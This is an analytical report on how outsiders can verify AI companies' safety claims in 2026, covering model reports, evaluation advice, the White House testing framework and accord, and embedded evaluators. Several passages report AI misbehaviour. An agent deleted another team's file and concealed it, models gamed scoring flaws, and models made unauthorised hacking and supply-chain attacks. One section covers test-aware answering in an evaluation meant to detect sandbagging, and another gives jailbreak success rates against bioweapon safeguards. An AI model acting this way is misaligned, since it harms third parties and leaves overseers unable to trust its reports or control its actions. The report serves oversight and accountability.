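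Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and a late report doesn't prove otherwise. Companies also promise to report publicly on their models, but neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House commitments set a deadline. PauseAI accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of the promise on assessment.

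PauseAI has a better case on Google's promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess risk. Google could have kept this promise with one sentence, and journalists had asked it directly for the information. It gave part of the answer in late April and more in August. Most people would expect such an explanation while the information is still useful, although Google could argue that it complied late, since the commitment sets no deadline.

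The "experimental" label is the weakest part of Google's position. The risk from a model depends on who can use it and for what, and anyone could use this one. If experimental models are exempt from reporting, a company can avoid reporting on its best model for as long as it likes by calling it experimental.

PauseAI campaigns against the direction of the industry and says openly that it wants to help future regulation pass, so it had reason to choose a prominent case. Google published more than several of its competitors. It also isn't obvious that a report should be due on the day of release, since a hard deadline might push safety teams to rush their tests. A company could instead promise a report within, say, 30 days. Readers would then also need the test dates to check that the company ran the tests before the release. Meeting the parliamentarians' third request would give readers the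 dates of outside tests.

In the same year, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. That fits the narrow scope of the July 2023 White House text, but it lets the company decide which of its models the commitment covers. Meta did publish a model card for Llama 4, but according to Nolan it was about as thin as Google's first one. Meta said it had tested the model for biological and cyber threats but didn't share the results, so readers learn only that the company says it kept its promise.

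### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

By 2026, models worked through long tasks with tools, and their scores depended heavily on the software around them, which OpenAI calls the harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outside evaluators to start by stating which kind of claim they are testing, because each kind needs a different setup.

An evaluator comparing two models should give both the same tasks, budget and scoring, and either the same harness or a standard set chosen in advance. To find the most that one model can do, it should use the best harness and the largest budget that a capable user might reasonably have. A fair comparison can therefore understate what both models can do. To test a claim that safeguards hold, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could manage.

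When the British institute raised the token budget in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe such a result as a lower bound on the model's capability. It calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure". Stein-Perlman had accused OpenAI and its competitors of much the same thing a year earlier.

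Scores can also be too high. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The UK AISI used an automated monitor to read models' reasoning and actions in a July 2026 analysis of rule-breaking in its tests, and warned that the monitor might miss some cases. A score doesn't mean much until someone has read the transcripts, which readers of a model report usually don't have.

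Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but it may have done so because it suspected an alignment test. Apollo found clear signs of this suspicion in 52% of these runs, compared with none in the control runs.

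OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation and the checks for distortions like these. The list is thorough about what affects the score, but it omits how humans performed and which result would have changed the conclusion, both of which STREAM includes. An evaluator could follow the whole list and still leave readers unsure whether the score indicates a dangerous capability. The advice also allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, and it leaves open how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

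### System cards in late 2026

Model reports now show more clearly which tests count towards which thresholds. Readers in 2025 often had to guess. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separately lists the tests used to assess High and Critical biological capability, Critical cyber capability and High self-improvement, and puts others under "additional informational assessments". The card also has a change log and a section on how OpenAI uses the models internally.

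Anthropic's RNA test of Mythos 5.1, sixteen months after the Opus 4 report, also does much better on the list at the start of this section. But Anthropic still doesn't say in advance which results will decide the overall CB-2 verdict.

More disclosure has made the cards harder to read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips much of OpenAI's card because many things in it have to be included in case something goes wrong but look exactly as one would expect. Few readers can tell which parts they can skip. Companies could help by putting the decisive evidence for each verdict first, along with any evidence against it.

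### What outsiders can test for themselves

Once a model is on sale, outsiders no longer depend entirely on the developer's account. On 1 December 2026, the start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from safety tests that the company writes and runs on new releases. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, its sister model Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash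 in 62.8%. The difference between Astra and Sol could easily be chance, but the difference between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be chance.

Gray Swan also tests whether tricks can get a model to help with biological weapons. A single attempt got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time, and past those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. The lower figure is less comforting than it looks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of 2.9%, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after 24 tries:

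1 − (1 − 0.029)^24 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may notice someone who keeps trying, so this is only a rough guide to what the percentage means.

Results like these let outsiders check, without the developer's help, its claims that its safeguards are strong or that its agents behave well. Readers do have to trust Gray Swan, which keeps its test questions private. But Gray Swan didn't build these models, and a rival tester can buy the same access and publish different results.

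Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A model sold to the public refuses dangerous requests, so a low score on a weapons test may show only that the refusals work. The exception is a model that anyone can download, because outsiders can remove its refusals.

For other models, testers need versions that the public can't buy, so a customer with an ordinary account can't repeat the tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British institute AISI, describes attacks on a simulated company network in which nobody had planted a way in. Both models succeeded with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the institute notes that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on tests run before the model's release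 with the filters off, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Internal use is even harder for outsiders to check. A company may use a model in its own research for weeks before selling it, or never sell it, and outsiders can't test a model they don't know about. They have to rely on what the company writes in a section like the one in the GPT-6.2 card, unless the law requires more or an evaluator has confidential access.

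Model reports mostly address just one of the eight questions, the one about methods and results, and the better reports of 2026 answer it well for individual tests. The Gemini dispute depended on the wording of the promise, which did not define what counted as a release or set a deadline for the report.

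## The White House testing framework and accord of 2026

Gray Swan has to wait until a model goes on sale, but a government can ask to see it earlier and to get a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. In 2026 the Trump administration set up two voluntary schemes. In June it ordered a framework for government testing of unreleased models, which it finished by August but didn't publish. In September six companies signed a published accord in which they promise outside audits but say very little about what an audit involves.

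### Earlier agreements with government institutes

Governments had tested unreleased models before 2026. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

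These arrangements depended on the companies' goodwill. Google, for example, shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing it to the public. But outsiders could read some of the institutes' findings, including those on hacking from the British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In an executive order of 2 June, Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks for the scheme.

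Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, which is about the longest access that evaluators reported in the survey by Charnock and colleagues. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum. A developer that gives access for only three days still satisfies the wording, so the number doesn't help an outsider identify a breach.

Because the benchmarks are classified, only people with security clearance can see the tasks, which may exclude most of the developer's own staff. If the NSA tells a company that its model is worryingly good at breaking into networks, the company may not be able to find out which tasks the model solved. It would then have to take the result on trust, much as the public does when it reads a company's model report.

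The order applies to "covered frontier models", so someone has to determine which models qualify. Under the July 2023 commitments, anyone could at least argue about whether a new model was more powerful than GPT-4. If officials decide coverage from a score on a classified benchmark, only they and the developer will know whether a model was in scope. A developer that never submits its model may never get a score. If a new model is then released with no sign of government testing, outsiders can't tell whether the developer skipped the tests or didn't have to take them.

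The order also rules out licensing, under which a developer would need the government's permission to release a model. A bad test result therefore doesn't stop a release. The government can still warn the developer, and most companies would probably think hard before ignoring a warning from the NSA, but the company decides. The clause fits the administration's general approach. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

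### A framework that few people have read

The order is public, but the framework that implements it is not. The administration met its 1 August deadline for completing the framework. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). That week, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, although many of its details remained confidential.

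The White House previewed the framework for a selected group of technology companies in August. It generally left smaller and open-source developers out of those conversations, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing what is in the framework. When Stan reported on the letter on 9 September, 39 days after the framework was completed, the White House still hadn't published it.

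Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, releases a model and announces that it "took part fully" in the government's testing. That could mean it gave the NSA a helpful-only version for 30 days and fixed every problem the agency found, or that it gave the agency the finished model for a weekend and ignored the results. Readers who don't know the rules can't tell what full participation requires, so they learn almost nothing from the announcement. This also hurts Larkfield if it behaved well, because it can't show that it did more than a careless competitor.

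One advantage of the scheme over most company-run testing is that the company doesn't select the evidence if the NSA runs its own tests on the model. The agency also knows far more than a nonprofit about what a capable hacker needs. Officials with clearance could check whether a developer handed over its model and how the model performed. This is independent verification, and it could prevent harm even if nobody else learns about it.

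The public can rely on this testing only as far as it trusts the administration to act on bad results. In September, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and stressed that the United States was ahead of China (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A government that sees AI as a race has a reason not to delay an American model. It also has a strong reason to take hacking seriously, because its own networks are targets. Without published results, outsiders can't tell which reason weighs more when a test goes badly.

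### What needs to stay secret

Keeping the benchmarks themselves secret is easy to defend. Publishing a hacking test would spoil it as a test of future models. It would also help attackers if a task relies on a software flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed or copies the layout of a real network. A foreign government might even learn from the scoring which attacks American officials fear most.

The rules around the benchmarks are less sensitive than the tasks, because nobody can break into a network by knowing that a developer must hand over its model a certain number of days before release or reply to the findings in writing. The White House could publish the procedure and keep the tasks in a classified annex. It could also let companies say when they submitted a model and for how long. That information would have settled much of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

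Secrecy is easier to defend for the coverage cut-off, because a developer that knew the cut-off could train its model to score just below it, or submit an early snapshot that does. But the White House has already shown the framework to the big companies, which build most of the models that could come near a cut-off. The developers that haven't seen it are the least able to game it, which weakens the argument for keeping it secret.

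Those smaller developers also have practical reasons to want the text. Knowing how long a review takes would let them start it in time for a planned launch, rather than risk learning of a delay after announcing the date. Developers that release their models for anyone to download have even more at stake. They can't take a model back once people have copied it, so a warning after release is of little use.

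### The accord of 29 September

The second scheme began with a meeting of AI executives at the White House. On 29 September, Trump and six of them signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, in which he told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump posted the accord on Truth Social. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

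Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company implements "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
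2. The company empowers an internal team to ensure that these controls are operating as intended and that "any issues are remediated".
3. The company brings in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any issues.

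Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first seven companies to sign the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign. Their absence is a noticeable gap because both build their own models and published safety frameworks after Seoul.

The accord improves on the 2023 texts, which required nothing of a company if a test went badly. Its second and fourth layers require the company to fix the problems. They also involve the board, which Brundage and colleagues wanted because directors can overrule executives who are keen to launch a model. How much this helps will depend on the board. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair, so an independent committee would report to a board led by the person whose decisions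 it is checking.

The clause on hacking is the easiest part for outsiders to test. If a company's model breaks into somebody else's system, the victim has evidence that the company didn't select. The clause clearly responds to earlier incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing third-party systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An outsider who learned of a new case could reasonably say that the company had failed to "ensure" what it promised. The company might answer that it promised only controls aimed at preventing such incidents, and the wording partly supports that reading.

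The other commitments are harder to break because they are worded loosely. Companies "should" establish the four layers, and each company judges whether its controls are "robust" and what counts as an issue. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish anything. The accord is weaker on this point than the 2023 texts, which promised public reports on significant new models.

### What an audit would cover

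Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is narrower than assessing whether the controls are adequate.

Suppose Larkfield scans one in every 10,000 of its agents' actions for signs of hacking. The software runs on schedule and flags what it should, and staff follow up every flag. An auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, although Larkfield does not scan 99.99% of its agents' actions.

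Financial auditors handle a similar problem by asking whether a control is adequately designed and whether it works in practice. A strict AI auditor could try to do the same under the accord. Under the first layer, the controls' purpose includes ensuring that models don't hack, and the auditor could argue that a control that misses nearly everything can't serve that purpose. But Larkfield's lawyers would probably prefer the narrower reading, and the company's contract with its auditor will decide which reading applies.

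Audits of a company's controls can stay useful for longer than tests of its models. A test result applies to one version of one model, which the company may replace within months, while a monitoring system or a rule about who can approve a release may last through several models. The audit's findings would still go out of date if the company changed the control or if a new model could get around it.

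### The deadlines of December 2026

The September text contained no dates, but Trump had said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a White House AI task force formally adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December, its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

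The White House published the deadlines on X that evening. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, two of which concern the first layer. The list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The right-hand column below shows what an outsider could observe if a company did only what it promised.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could observe |
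|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap exists and what it contains |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check compliance | Nothing |

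The dates are still an improvement. Before December, a company that had done nothing could say it was working on all four layers. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and each can truthfully answer only yes or no. A company that refuses to answer will look as though it missed the deadline.

The roadmap is the only item that a company has to announce, assuming the announcement must be public. It could also make later promises easier to check. If Larkfield's roadmap said that it would monitor all internal use of its models by 1 June, outsiders would have a new claim and a date to follow up. A roadmap that promised to "continue strengthening safeguards throughout 2027" would also meet the deadline for announcing a roadmap, but it would give outsiders nothing specific to check.

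The other items are weaker. A company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting in January, so it can miss the date without breaking its commitment. The internal team now has to "monitor model safety", whereas the September text required it to ensure that problems get fixed, which is harder. The September wording still stands, but a company could meet the December deadline with a team that has no authority over anyone else.

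This power matters more than whether the team exists. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before one of its systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, and a new team with no more power than they had wouldn't have changed much.

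The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their controls. An auditor who starts in January may therefore have no written standards to audit against. This could help if the auditor advises on what the standards should include, but the company could also agree a narrow contract first and then write standards to fit it.

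### What the deadlines leave open

Several terms of the external audit are still undecided, so a company can hire an auditor by the end of December without giving the public much reason for confidence.

One open question is who qualifies as an auditor. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the pact names none. METR could qualify, but so could an accounting firm or a two-person consultancy. The auditor has to be "independent", but the company chooses and pays it, and the four layers set no test of independence. The companies could have adopted a test from AEF-1 or from the evaluators' open letter of September, which was published 11 days before the accord.

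Anthropic and OpenAI had already arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies before the White House announced the deadlines. Since the September text allows an "auditor or evaluator", both could probably say they had already met this deadline when it was announced. The deadline has more effect on companies with no such arrangement, although the same promise covers both a team of experienced evaluators with broad access and a short review by a newcomer.

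It is also unclear which standard the auditor would apply. When an accountant audits an American public company, one set of rules covers the accounts and another covers the auditor's work, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions. The AI auditor will start with the "minimum internal standards" that each company sets for itself, so six clean audits might reflect very different levels of safety. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which could fix this over time.

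The commitments also don't specify what access the auditor gets. To check that a monitoring system catches dangerous behaviour, an auditor may need to see the raw logs, talk privately to the staff who review them and try to evade the system. A company could instead offer only a slide presentation and a folder of policies, and this would still count as hiring an auditor. An auditor who saw only those materials might not know what was missing.

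The companies also don't promise to publish the auditor's report, a summary of it or even the auditor's name. The board committee receives the results, but the public would learn of a critical finding only if the company released it or somebody leaked it.

Finally, Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company that signs a contract on 31 December could release a dozen models over the next two years while still undergoing its first audit, and it would have met every deadline so far. Setting a due date for the first report would close this gap, as would requiring the auditor to complete a minimum set of checks before each major release.

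The companies could settle most of these points by publishing their contracts with the auditors. They might need to redact some security clauses, but they would have little basis for withholding the auditors' names on public safety grounds.

### The argument about self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. If a company doesn't hire an auditor, the administration can complain publicly or exclude it from the next meeting, but the accord provides no penalty.

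Defenders of the accord can point to how quickly it was made. Congress was deadlocked on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had made an earlier task force's recommendations obsolete. A law that specified particular tests could also become obsolete before it took effect. The companies signed the accord at one meeting and agreed on dates for it about nine weeks later. Zuckerberg said at the time that "this is a start", and the December deadlines are some evidence that he was right.

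Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord's intention balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) likewise considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

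The critics doubt that companies will police themselves when it is against their interests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Some critics also objected to the vague language. Even Amodei, who signed, said that the mechanism to address the risks was "still under discussion".

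The 2023 commitments support the critics on at least one point. The Biden administration also presented them as a first step towards binding law, but no federal law had followed by the time it left office. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised them before. The signatories accept that it may make sense "over time" to turn the accord into law, but Trump opposes federal legislation, so any tightening in the near term will probably have to come from the companies and the task force.

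Asked about oversight, Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. That fits poorly with the third layer. He may have meant government inspectors, and he is right that few people are qualified. But outside auditors face the same difficulty, and the accord depends on companies finding one who can overcome it.

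He added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers. The commission may matter more to promises like these than the agencies he named. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, the commission might have a case. It would have a much weaker case against a company that called its controls "robust", because a claim that vague is hard to criticize or prove false.

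Pascal prefers liability, which would produce evidence through lawsuits. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, a power that no auditor hired under the accord has. But a lawsuit begins only after something has gone wrong and can take years, so it can't replace testing before release.

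The administration could improve both schemes without waiting for Congress. It could publish the testing framework without the classified tasks, and the task force could ask each company to name its auditor and set a date for the first public report. None of these steps would disclose dangerous information. Other voluntary texts continue to appear, including the ten Dumfries House Principles of December 2026.

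Outsiders can't check compliance with the testing framework because they haven't read its rules, even if government testers have excellent access. The accord's text is public, so verifying compliance with it depends on whether outsiders could recognise a breach and on the auditor's independence, access and right to publish. After the December deadlines, outsiders will know whether each company has hired someone, but not whether that person can do the job.

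## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By mid-November 2026, before the accord had any deadlines, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises and see models and records that customers don't see. Before that, most outside evaluators had tested models from outside the company, and the company often decided what the public would read about the tests.

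### Testing on the company's terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the older arrangement. Outside organisations ran their own tests of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks on early versions of GPT-5. Some could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead. It changed the experiment in response to their comments and gave reasons for the suggestions it turned down. In a third kind of testing, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on helpful-only models and scored how much the models would help an expert or a novice.

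OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some declined. No payment depended on the result. But OpenAI reviewed and approved anything the assessors wanted to publish, checking it for confidentiality and accuracy.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published make the tester's own work confidential, along with the terms of the contract and every output of a model that OpenAI hasn't released. An early snapshot counts as unreleased even if a later version is on sale. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early snapshots as well as launch candidates. Under terms like these, a tester who found something alarming in an early snapshot would need OpenAI's written approval to publish it. In one excerpt, most of the confidentiality requirements expire after two years, when few people would still be using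 the model.

METR and Apollo Research published reports on OpenAI's models after such a review. But outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had ever blocked a report, because a blocked report would have left no trace.

Testers were also short of time and information. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* covered METR's complaint about its work on o3 and o4-mini. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through the kind of remote connection that customers use. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR had hoped to find the upper limit of the model's ability but ran out of sufficiently hard tasks. It concluded, based partly on trends from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably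 automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Even with more time, evaluators could not have found every risk by testing the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before it sells them. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which nobody can test by sending the model questions.

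Anthropic had already let METR see more than this when reviewing its risk reports. In the first review, METR (2025) read both redacted and unredacted drafts. In a later one, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could ask about anything it read, but it still depended on what Anthropic had written down or chose to tell it.

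### A pilot at four companies

In a broader exercise in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out in May and was an early use of the AEF-1 standard.

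The exercise covered models in internal use and put four competitors through the same process in the same month. A company that gives an evaluator much less than its rivals do is easier to spot this way than in a private arrangement.

METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR on this, but they no longer had to guess whether a missing passage would have changed those conclusions.

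### The terms agreed in autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted them to check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same pledge on 12 September.

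Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wanted evaluators to know as much about its systems as it did. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

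On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

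The terms for three of these teams compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, snapshots, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Company's power over the report | Can require redactions but can't veto it | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information and bars results on internal-only models |
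| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals to confirm facts affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions |

The companies differ considerably. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. This screening is sensible for people who will handle trade secrets, but it gives OpenAI some influence over who evaluates the company.

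The rule on internal-only models worries me more than the six-week limit. Transluce will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses but doesn't sell, and it can't publish any results about that model. Outsiders can at least partly study the released models in Transluce's report for themselves, but not the internal one. The unredacted findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than OpenAI's executives will read them.

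An unusual rule limits how Apollo Research can use what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't report it without finding the fact independently, for example in the logs, or getting OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but engineers may hesitate to raise concerns if the next step is a formal request to management.

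Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement. Under the old contracts, even the terms were confidential.

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on the company. Both arrangements improve on a general offer to pay every tester, even if OpenAI never tied its payments to results.

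OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay makes sense for security flaws, which software companies routinely get time to fix before researchers publish them. It makes less sense for a finding that a model misleads its users, because the report might not appear until after the model's release. In Anthropic's case, METR published its first assessment with extensive access on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, so Anthropic can't have delayed it for long.

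Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems about right. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may be useful, but it is closer to Deloitte's grading of Anthropic's bioweapon trial than to an independent check on OpenAI.

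### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, and notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He still thinks OpenAI picked credible evaluators and deserves some credit for setting up the programme voluntarily.

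The accord specifies no level of access, so OpenAI may well have satisfied it. Altman's pledge is a better test because "employee level" has a fairly clear meaning. An employee on the safety team doesn't need a negotiated list of documents, and Transluce has said that its access falls short of employee level. Outsiders can say with some confidence that the pilot does not yet fulfill the pledge.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. The pilot will look like a reasonable first step if that access approaches an employee's, but OpenAI could instead keep running pilots while saying that full access is coming.

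### METR's review of the misalignment case

On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published a review under the older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but asked for no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

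The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of mid-July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. A misaligned model might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August, but said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

As part of its case, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. It also argued that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that monitoring, restricted computing environments and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not a third-party review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

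METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

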